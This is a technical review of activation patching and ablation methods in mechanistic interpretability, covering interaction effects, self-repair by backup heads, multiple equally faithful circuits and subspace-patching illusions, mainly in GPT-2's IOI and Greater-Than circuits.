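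These gaps are large enough to decide whether a claim holds. Ablating every head in the model causes a loss of 3.68 logits. Head 9.9 accounts for about 70% of that total when measured by denoising and 8% when measured by noising. If a researcher used the denoising figure to claim that the head accounts for at least half of the behaviour, an interaction larger than 2.575 − 0.5 × 3.68 = 0.735 logits would overturn the claim. The actual interaction is about three times as large.

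The PIE also varies a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation across prompts is larger than its average size. With 1,000 prompts, the averages are precise (2.575 ± 0.073 for head 9.9), but they do not predict a head's PIE on a particular prompt.

### Several components at once

A circuit claim concerns a whole set of components, which can also interact with each other. For two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction by ablating each alone and then both together. Writing Y(A) for the logit difference with A ablated and Y(∅) for the intact model,

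xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

The joint effect of ablating both is then the sum of their separate NIEs plus xINT. A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone, as with overlapping heads. A negative value means that each matters less, for example because one supplies the other's input. (These signs are the reverse of INT's, which is negative for overlapping heads.)

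In the Greater-Than circuit, ablating the MLP in layer 1 reduces performance by 0.374 logits and ablating the one in layer 2 reduces it by 0.517, which adds up to 0.891. Ablating both reduces it by 1.107, so their cross-interaction (xINT) is 0.216. In the paper that first described this circuit, most of the early MLPs form a chain in which each relies on those before it, but layer 2's MLP does not rely on layer 1's. A chain would give negative cross-interactions, but layer 2's MLP has positive ones with the MLPs in layers 1 and 3, so it partly does the same job as they do.

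For larger sets, the same bookkeeping continues upwards. The cross-interaction of three components is whatever remains of their joint effect after subtracting their three separate effects and the three pairwise cross-interactions. The general formula for a set T is

xINT(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R)

where the sum runs over every subset R of T, including the empty set. Adding the cross-interactions of all groups of two or more to the separate NIEs gives the exact effect of ablating the whole set. But 26 heads form more than 67 million such groups. Nobody can measure all of these terms, and the scores of single heads leave every one of them out.

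The measured terms fit the known roles. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have negative cross-interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads use the other heads' output. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have positive cross-interactions, up to 0.630 logits for heads 8.6 and 10.7. This is probably because S-inhibition heads also steer the negative name movers towards "Mary", and the negative name movers then lower its logit. Ablating the S-inhibition heads has the side benefit of disrupting this, but only if the negative name movers are still there.

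### Heads that help or hurt

Cross-interactions also explain why knocking out an entire model can do less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues found this for IOI and Greater-Than when they replaced activations with those from a matched prompt, but not when they used zero ablation. They concluded that a knockout by itself is not enough to judge a circuit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues broke the effect down using their 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. The table shows the drop, in logits, that each knockout causes relative to the intact model.

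| | Outside heads intact | Outside heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | 1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | 4.75 | 3.68 |

Ablating both the circuit and the 118 outside heads causes a drop of 3.68 logits, whereas the drop would be 6.19 if their effects added up. The cross-interaction is therefore −2.52 (the last digit differs because of rounding). The outside heads help when the circuit is intact, since removing them causes a drop of 1.44 logits. Once the circuit is ablated, removing them recovers 1.07 logits, so they must have been harmful.

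These results are consistent because what the outside heads do depends on the input they receive from the circuit. With every head ablated, no information about the names in the prompt can reach the last position, so the model should show no preference on average. With only the circuit ablated, the logit difference is about 1.07 lower than with every head ablated, which means the outside heads push the model towards "John", the wrong name. This may be because some of them copy any name they attend to. "John" occurs twice, so such heads would favour it unless the S-inhibition heads steered them away. They would then help in the intact model and do harm without the circuit, although confirming this would require tracing what the individual heads copy.

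Dividing the loss of 4.75 by 3.68 would attribute 129% of the behaviour to the circuit. Part of that loss comes from 118 heads working without their normal input, in a state that the intact model may never reach. The size of the loss is therefore not especially strong evidence that the circuit is necessary, and the logit difference after a knockout is a poor estimate of what those heads contribute in normal use.

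### Removing the interaction or using it

Ranking heads by PIE would remove INT from the scores, but it would also miss much of the circuit. The duplicate token, previous token and induction heads all have a PIE near or below zero because the ABC prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring a head that detects repetition can redirect the name movers' attention, but there is no "Mary" for them to attend to. Only a head whose own output carries the name can raise the name's logit in that run. A researcher who kept the top 26 heads by PIE would therefore include most of the name movers but exclude most of the heads that direct their attention.

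Swapping the two names to make the prompts closer makes the interaction much smaller, but the heads that only signal repetition then don't show up in either ranking. Treating the whole circuit as one component doesn't solve the problem either, since the −2.52 logits are an interaction between the circuit and everything outside it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend using INT as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that this quantity can describe a real biological process. In one of their examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, so the whole effect is interaction. Radiation that permanently damages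 the gonads causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so its effect through that damage is a pure indirect effect. The difference matters to a doctor because stopping the exposure helps only in the first case.

The IOI heads can be read in a similar way. A large positive INT with a PIE near zero, as in head 5.5, suggests that a head works only as part of a larger mechanism. A large negative INT, as in head 9.9, suggests that other components can replace much of what the head does. Heimersheim and Nanda had already described these two situations as AND gates and OR gates. INT also measures how strongly a head fits either description, and it detects cases that fit neither, such as the negative name movers.

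However, INT doesn't reveal which other components are involved, and its sign can mislead. Five of the eight backup heads have negative INT, as one would expect from heads with overlapping roles. But head 11.2, which interacts most strongly with the three name movers (a cross-interaction of 0.596 logits), has an INT of only 0.002. Head 10.10 has a clearly negative INT of −0.368 but almost no cross-interaction with the name movers (−0.015). Screening heads by INT alone would have led a researcher to follow up 10.10 instead of 11.2. INT takes little enough compute to report next to every patching score, and a large value is a good reason to distrust a claim based on noising or denoising alone, but a component with a small value may still be part of a backup mechanism.

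## Could another pathway do the same job unnoticed?

A network can have two complete routes to the same answer, and patching either one alone may then change nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a small network whose input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so Y always equals X.

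Setting only A or only B to 0 doesn't change Y, because the other node still carries the input. Judged by these two ablations, neither node matters. Yet a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, because Y still equals X when B is ablated. The circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both nodes are also perfectly faithful.

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that passes the test. Here that rule excludes {A, B}, the only complete description of the network, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No general preference for one kind of circuit can break the tie, because A and B are interchangeable.

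A different intervention distinguishes between these explanations. If X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. If B were the whole mechanism, the output would be 0. The same experiment on B rules out {A}, so only {A, B} remains. This intervention amounts to denoising, since 1 is the value A takes on the other input.

This is overdetermination, where several causes are present and each is sufficient by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes it from underspecification, where many explanations fit the same data because researchers have only observed the system, not intervened on it. Restricting the kinds of explanation helps with underspecification, but overdetermination calls for more kinds of intervention. If at least one circuit fits all the results exactly, adding a new kind of intervention can shrink the set of circuits that fit but never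 enlarge it.

Denoising exposes B here only because B is active. Suppose instead that B is a dormant backup that copies X only when A is 0. The table shows how much of the behaviour each patch destroys (noising) or restores (denoising).

| Patch | Both nodes active | B dormant |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 0% | 0% |
| Noise B | 0% | 0% |
| Denoise A | 100% | 100% |
| Denoise B | 100% | 0% |
| Noise A and B together | 100% | 100% |

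When B is dormant, patching B alone has no effect, so its INT is zero too. A study that patches one component at a time can therefore miss a pathway that could produce the whole behaviour. A circuit containing only B would still pass a faithfulness test, because ablating A switches B on.

### Self-repair in real models

When experimenters ablate part of a language model, later components often make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit are an early example. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla compensate for each other in a similar way, which they named the Hydra effect.

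In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically. They attributed part of it to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and so amplifies whatever is left after an ablation. Another part came from a few late MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head's output and counteract it less when that head is ablated. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

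Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured self-repair in the IOI circuit. Removing all three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference on their prompts only from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. The eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution to the logits, from 0.57 to 1.68.

To check that this increase kept the behaviour going, they removed the name movers again and froze the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, removing the name movers would therefore have lowered the logit difference by about 0.85, or 33% of the behaviour. The ordinary ablation showed only a third of that drop. A claim that the name movers account for less than a fifth of the behaviour would pass the ordinary test but fail the one with frozen backups.

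### Looking for backups after removing the original

The dormant node in the small network becomes visible once A is gone, since ablating B then destroys the behaviour. Gong and colleagues turn this into a search method. Given a set of primary heads, they

1. ablate each other head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes;
2. remove the primary heads;
3. ablate each other head again and measure how much the output changes now;
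4. rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

The method measures the change over all possible next tokens, so it doesn't require the right answer. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates. The growth in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the removed set, so there is no need to measure those interactions one by one.

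They tested the method by removing the three name movers and checking where the eight known backups ranked among the remaining 141 heads. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Ranking heads by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating them in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
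| Effect of ablating them after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

With an AUC of 0.603, about 53 of the 133 other heads rank above a typical backup head, compared with about eight at 0.941. The higher AUC narrows the search to a list a researcher could check by hand, but it would still contain a fair number of false positives.

The improvement depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers did. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Normalisation doesn't explain the result, since the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held its rescaling fixed.

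However, a measure of which heads are active together, without any removal, reached 0.93, which suggests that the backups are at least partly detectable in the intact model. In a further test, the damage from removing the measure's top heads along with the name movers was a worse match for the damage from removing the real backups.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, heads with more growth also tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads that the method selected completed circuits better than adding random heads, and in five of those models it also did better than adding the next-strongest induction heads.

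The method also requires a researcher to name the primary set. That suits a developer who has found one circuit for deception and wants to know what would replace it. But the method would miss two backups that can each fully replace the other, because once the original is removed, ablating either one alone changes nothing. To find them, the developer would have to ablate both together, which again requires searching through combinations.

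### Switching on or easing off

Ahmad and colleagues argue that "backup" compensation is already present in the intact model, as a steady push against the component that experimenters later remove. In their view, ablation releases this compensation rather than activating a component that was waiting for a failure.

A single ablation can't distinguish these accounts, because it gives only a before and an after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore change a component by degrees. Let a be its activation on one prompt and a′ its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. At dose λ, they set the component to

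(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the other prompt's activation, as in an ordinary patch. At each dose, they measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer. If that component switches on when something fails, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. They found something close to a straight line:

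E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the later component's contribution at dose 0, and γ (gamma) is the slope. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the earlier one's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. For one neuron in Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, own is −0.33 on true statements and γ is −0.73. The neuron lowers the right answer's score by 1.06 logits in the intact model and by 0.33 at dose 0, but raises it by 0.40 at dose −1. An experimenter who saw only the first and last of these effects would probably conclude that a backup had switched on.

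In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Across four models from different companies, they tested 81 directions (mostly single neurons) downstream of the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 directions, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 also predicted later measurements at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

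They then tried the IOI circuit, changing name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Of the ten heads in later layers that this could affect, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, while the steepest among the backups was −0.127, for head 11.2. At dose 0, where the name movers no longer favour either name, 10.7 therefore contributes 0.89 logits more than usual and 11.2 only 0.13 more. Most of the compensation in this experiment comes from a head that stops suppressing the correct name.

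This doesn't explain all of the known backups, though. Two of the eight sit in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, where the change can't reach them, and two more have slopes indistinguishable from zero. Only four of the eight follow the law. (Ahmad and colleagues count a fifth, 11.6, which is not on the original list.)

The two accounts are also less opposed than they seem. The backups in Gong and colleagues' experiment already contributed 0.57 logits before anyone removed the name movers, so they were partly active rather than dormant. The results are hard to compare directly because one team removed three heads and the other swapped two between prompts.

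If the law holds for a component, researchers can predict how strongly it will compensate before they ablate anything. They can estimate the slope from a small change of dose, and a full swap then changes the contribution by −2γ. This change is 0.25 logits for head 11.2 and 1.77 logits for head 10.7. A circuit claim with a tipping point of 0.5 logits would therefore withstand compensation from head 11.2 but not from head 10.7.

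Ahmad and colleagues can also rank the slopes without running the model, by checking how well the earlier component's output direction aligns with what the later one reads. The rank correlation with the measured slopes was 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But alignment doesn't give the slope's sign or its size in logits, so researchers can only use it to choose which components to test first.

The law applies only to doses between −1 and 1, because the response levels off outside that range. Common ablations often fall outside it, as mean ablation of head 9.6 does on 40% of prompt pairs. Even within the range, the test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a slightly curved line fitted better than a straight one. The most important limit for a safety case, which Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, is that their results don't rule out a component with a slope near zero that switches on only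 after an ablation. A linear prediction would estimate such a pathway's effect as zero, whatever its true size.

### Different circuits for the same task

If a network has several sufficient pathways, a search for a single circuit may return any of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

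Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, each in several places in the network. Even perfect scores on the field's standard tests were therefore not enough to determine which algorithm this network used or where.

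*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in GPT-2. Its method learns which of about 32,500 connections to keep, sets the rest to zero, and penalises connections that belong to circuits it has already found. On the IOI task, it produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right name on every prompt, although they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is roughly twice what chance would produce, though the paper describes it as close to chance.

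Ablating a circuit can also disable an alternative that shares some of its parts. Chen and colleagues studied two circuits that share 96 connections. When they removed either one and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though almost all of the other circuit was still in place. That other circuit scores 100% by itself once the shared connections are restored and everything outside it is silenced. So a drop to chance doesn't rule out an alternative, even one as large as the circuit itself.

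Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. A core of 11 connections would be small, but 20 random sets of connections would almost certainly have none in common, and the 11 alone still produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

They reduced these 11 to a single route of three connections, which runs from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. It reaches 86.7% accuracy, even though head 10.7 works against the right answer in the full model. The route probably succeeds because the head has lost the inputs that steer its attention. Without them, the head attends evenly to the whole prompt and lowers the logit of each name in it, and it lowers "John" more because that name occurs twice. If so, the route gets the right answer by a method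 that the full model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues distinguish their circuits from backups by saying that all the circuits are active in normal operation. A circuit's accuracy in isolation doesn't establish this. In the network with the dormant node, a circuit containing only B also scores perfectly, although B does nothing until A is ablated.

Removing any one of the same three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing them one at a time therefore misses an effect of nearly 70 percentage points. This result is odd for connections in series, since removing one already breaks the route, so they presumably matter through other routes as well.

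Some of the variety among circuits comes from the search itself. Chen and colleagues ran another method several times, first requiring the circuit only to produce the right name. Of the 644 connections that appeared in at least one run, 35 appeared in every run. When they required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every token, 226 of 787 appeared in every run. As in the small network, fewer circuits meet a stricter requirement.

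The variety may also have no effect on what the circuits compute, as Makou and colleagues found for their copying task. They extracted separate circuits for common, rare and intermediate tokens, and each circuit also worked on the other kinds of token. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms, and the tests distinguished between the two.

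They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides missing pathways. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every circuit component, not just the ones the search selected. Doing this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so nearly all of a circuit's apparent success can come from connections outside it.

Limited data also makes the discovered circuits vary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) reran circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and on paraphrased prompts, and got very different circuits. Even exact patching effects varied widely from prompt to prompt. They interpret this as a sign that several explanations fit equally well. But noisy scores would also produce different circuits in a model with only one mechanism, so instability alone isn't evidence of a second pathway.

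### Comparing with a random network

An automated search might find a plausible-looking circuit even where no mechanism exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis of the time found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons without correcting for chance.

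The paper proposes a similar check for neural networks. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older Google language model, predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. Much of the information was already in the words and survived the random layers.

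The paper applies the test only to probes, but it would be useful for circuits too. If Chen and colleagues' search could find accurate IOI circuits in a network with random weights, the accuracy of the circuits it finds in GPT-2 would mean little. But passing the test wouldn't rule out a second pathway. In the two-node network, the circuits {A} and {B} could each beat every random copy and still leave out half of the mechanism.

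### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers choosing among several circuits usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether this selects the better circuit. It compares pairs of equal-size circuits, first using one set of prompts to score each circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely its output probabilities match the full model's. It then measures how often each circuit gives the full model's answer on new prompts (or, for Greater-Than, the correct answer). A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the new prompts.

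The pairs came from four automated search methods applied to four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI.

| Ablation used to score faithfulness | Pairs misranked, by search method | Average loss in misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 13–24% | 0.9–2.0 percentage points |
| Mean | 19–46% | 1.3–4.3 percentage points |
| Zero | 38–44% | 1.4–11.8 percentage points |

Random guessing would misrank about half of the pairs, so faithfulness is informative under resampling but not much better than chance under zero ablation. The losses under resampling are also small. Some misranking is expected, because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals, and a tiny change in probability can flip a close decision. Two circuits that differ on one or two answers in a hundred may be too similar for the score to separate.

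Larger errors do occur. In a second experiment, the paper swapped some components of published circuits for others. Under zero ablation on the Greater-Than task, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 53% of pairs, and choosing it lost 26 percentage points on average. Other faithfulness metrics often led to the same mistakes, so agreement between metrics provides little reassurance.

The paper attributes these errors to the altered environment in which an ablated circuit runs. In a test on 100 misranked pairs, restoring some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, without changing the circuits themselves, corrected the ranking in 96. The search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, so luck may have helped, but each correction also had to hold on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the possible groups of signals was enough, typically 17 connections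 into a single component. So the choice between two circuits can depend on a small number of connections that at least one of them leaves out.

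## Can a patch give the right answer through a pathway the model never uses?

Patching overlooked a pathway in the previous examples, but it can also make an unimportant component look important by activating a pathway that is inactive on every natural prompt. This pathway may produce the output that the experimenter's hypothesis predicts, and the experimenter would then conclude that the model stores some information in the patched part, although the model never uses that part in this way. This is more likely when researchers patch only part of a component's activation, because they have infinitely many parts to choose from.

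### Patching a single direction

An MLP layer usually does several jobs at once, and many researchers think that the features a model uses correspond to directions in the space of its activations. They therefore patch one direction at a time. To patch along a direction v (a vector of length 1), they measure how far the source and target activations extend along v, then shift the target until the two match:

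patched = target + (p_source − p_target)·v

Here p_source and p_target are the two extents along v. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Researchers can't try every direction, so they often find v by training. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts v until patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching along a direction v can mislead. The patch works only if the two prompts' activations differ along v and changes along v affect the later layers. A direction the model uses meets both conditions, but so can a v that combines two unrelated directions, each meeting only one. The activations differ along the first direction, called causally disconnected, but the difference doesn't affect later layers. They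 are the same along the second, called dormant, although a different value there would change the output.

Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Suppose that a layer's activation is (1, 0) on the source prompt and (−1, 0) on the target prompt. Later layers ignore the first coordinate. They multiply the second by 4 and add the result to the logit difference, but it is 0 on both prompts, so this layer contributes nothing to either answer. Now patch along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71):

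1. The source extends 0.71 along v and the target −0.71, a difference of 1.41.
2. Moving the target by 1.41 along v adds (1, 1) to it.
3. The patched activation is (0, 1).
4. Later layers find a 1 in the second coordinate and add 4 logits.

| What the experimenter patches | Patched activation | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
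| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 4 |

Patching one direction within the activation adds 4 logits, even though patching the whole activation has no effect. The one-direction patch turns a difference that doesn't affect later layers into a change that does. If v makes an angle θ with the first axis, the second coordinate moves by 2·cos θ·sin θ, which is largest at 45°. Training v to maximize the effect will therefore lead to the 45° direction, and Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture also maximizes the effect in the general case.

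A real MLP layer has many directions that could make this possible. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 activations and then maps them linearly to an output of 768 numbers, so the activations can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting anything downstream.

### Name order and the Eiffel Tower

In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name, mostly using its position in the first clause. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space that carries this position information. They patched between prompts that differ only in whether "Mary" or "John" comes first, so a successful patch makes GPT-2 small give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

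They trained one DAS direction in the MLP of layer 8, which sits between the two groups of heads but has no significant role in the circuit Wang and colleagues described, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed from each direction the part that has no effect downstream. For the residual stream, this is the part that doesn't affect the three name movers' queries.

| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
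|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A drop of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

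The MLP results follow the pattern of the two-dimensional example. One direction has far more effect than the whole layer that contains it, and most of this effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The residual stream direction passes the same test. It is also close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

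Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names and sentence templates. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect doesn't require the layer to have learned anything about names.

In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern for facts. They used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls correctly. For example, they patched from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" to try to change "Paris" to "Rome". Patching along trained directions in the MLP layers made such changes, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction. Patching a whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

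This may explain a puzzling result about ROME, a technique that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights. Hase and colleagues found that these edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction. Without its ignored part, that intervention scores below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model assigns the new answer a probability of 1. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

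They expect the problem to be common. If two components communicate through the residual stream, any MLP between them receives the signal, so its activations will differ between prompts. The MLP can also write to the direction that the second component reads. It therefore meets both conditions for the problem, whether or not the model uses it for the task.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the geometric argument and agree that such cases will be common. But they argue that activations reflect whatever varies between inputs, and that there is no reason why this variation should avoid directions that later layers ignore. A test that removes the ignored part of a direction could therefore reject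 good explanations.

Their main example is a tiny network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals x. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) also changes the output to 5, but it does this by producing the state (3, 2, 1), in which the second unit, normally 0, is 2.

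Wu and colleagues apply the test to the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8, 20% of the original effect, so this direction fails the test even though it is obviously genuine.

However, this 20% comes from the vector's length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, so the patch swaps only a fifth of what it should. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the direction keeps its whole effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. The test still can't distinguish the two directions in the tiny network, because the supposedly illusory one also keeps its whole effect after rescaling. The output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), so removing the ignored part of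 either vector leaves the same line. The example therefore supports their doubts about the test, but not through the calculation they give. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish directions, as it did in the table above.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the tiny network has a second, equally valid description. In rotated coordinates it computes x − x + x, and the "illusory" direction carries one of the three copies. Under this description, the patch separates two existing pathways that normally cancel, rather than creating a new one. Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility and think it unlikely in real models. They argue that the directions exist even in an MLP with random weights, and that it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components contained a pair of strong signals that almost exactly cancel.

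The two groups also disagree about the experiments. Wu and colleagues think flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, because their own DAS studies routinely reach much higher figures, such as about 85%. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when almost nothing has changed. For example, it falls by about 50% if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 small starts from a logit difference of about 3.5 here, so a drop of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits, more than six times the 0.25-logit margin of the claim that the IOI circuit accounts for 80% of the behaviour.

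Their objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. According to the conference version, which Geiger also co-authored, the effect seems strongest when training overfits to a small dataset.

The remaining dispute is mostly about what a successful patch is supposed to explain. The diagonal patch in the two-dimensional example is good evidence that changing a direction can steer the output, but it doesn't support the claim that the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts, because the layer contributes nothing on those prompts. Wu and colleagues are right that the hidden structure is real and worth studying. But "illusion" is a fair word when a developer wants to monitor or remove a mechanism, because the developer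 needs to know what the model uses in deployment.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues make this dependence on the claim explicit in their theory. They call off-manifold states divergent. In their disc example, a patch that combined two natural states produced a state √2 times the disc's radius from its centre.

Only some pairs of states produce a patched state outside the disc. If the disc has radius r, and the patch takes a horizontal offset u from one state and a vertical offset w from the other, the patched state lies √(u² + w²) from the centre. It stays inside the disc if both original states lie within r/√2 of the centre, about 71% of the radius. Nearer the edge, some combinations fall outside. If natural states lie only on the circle, half of random patches land outside it and almost all the others land inside it, where there are no natural states either.

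Grant and colleagues prove that patching enough pairs will produce activations outside the manifold of natural ones, unless that manifold is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, where every combination of coordinate values is already natural. In real models, they found that three common methods produce activations that diverge from natural ones: DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. They stress that this divergence alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

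Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it, or if they respond only to a number's sign and the patch changes only its size. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs and thereby undermines the claim, so the same patch can be harmless to one claim and pernicious to another.

They illustrate this with three ReLU units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns a state to class A if the outputs sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. The experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to two natural class B states to try to turn them into class A states.

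| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B, case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B, case 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches give the intended answer, so the success rate is 100%. But one works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states.

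Moving each patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states is an obvious remedy, but it can reject a genuine result because a mixture of natural states need not be natural itself. In both cases, the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two class A states, where all three units output zero. Grant and colleagues note that the patched state in case 1 then no longer counts as class A, and take this as confirmation that its success depended on divergence. But the correction also undoes the patch in case 2, which used a natural unit.

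A patch can also do damage that shows up only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their example with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. The signal must exceed 1.25 to push any natural state into class C, but after the patch in case 1 it needs to exceed only 0.75. An experimenter who tests the patch only with weak signals would see the expected answer and miss this change.

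### Planting pathways in real models

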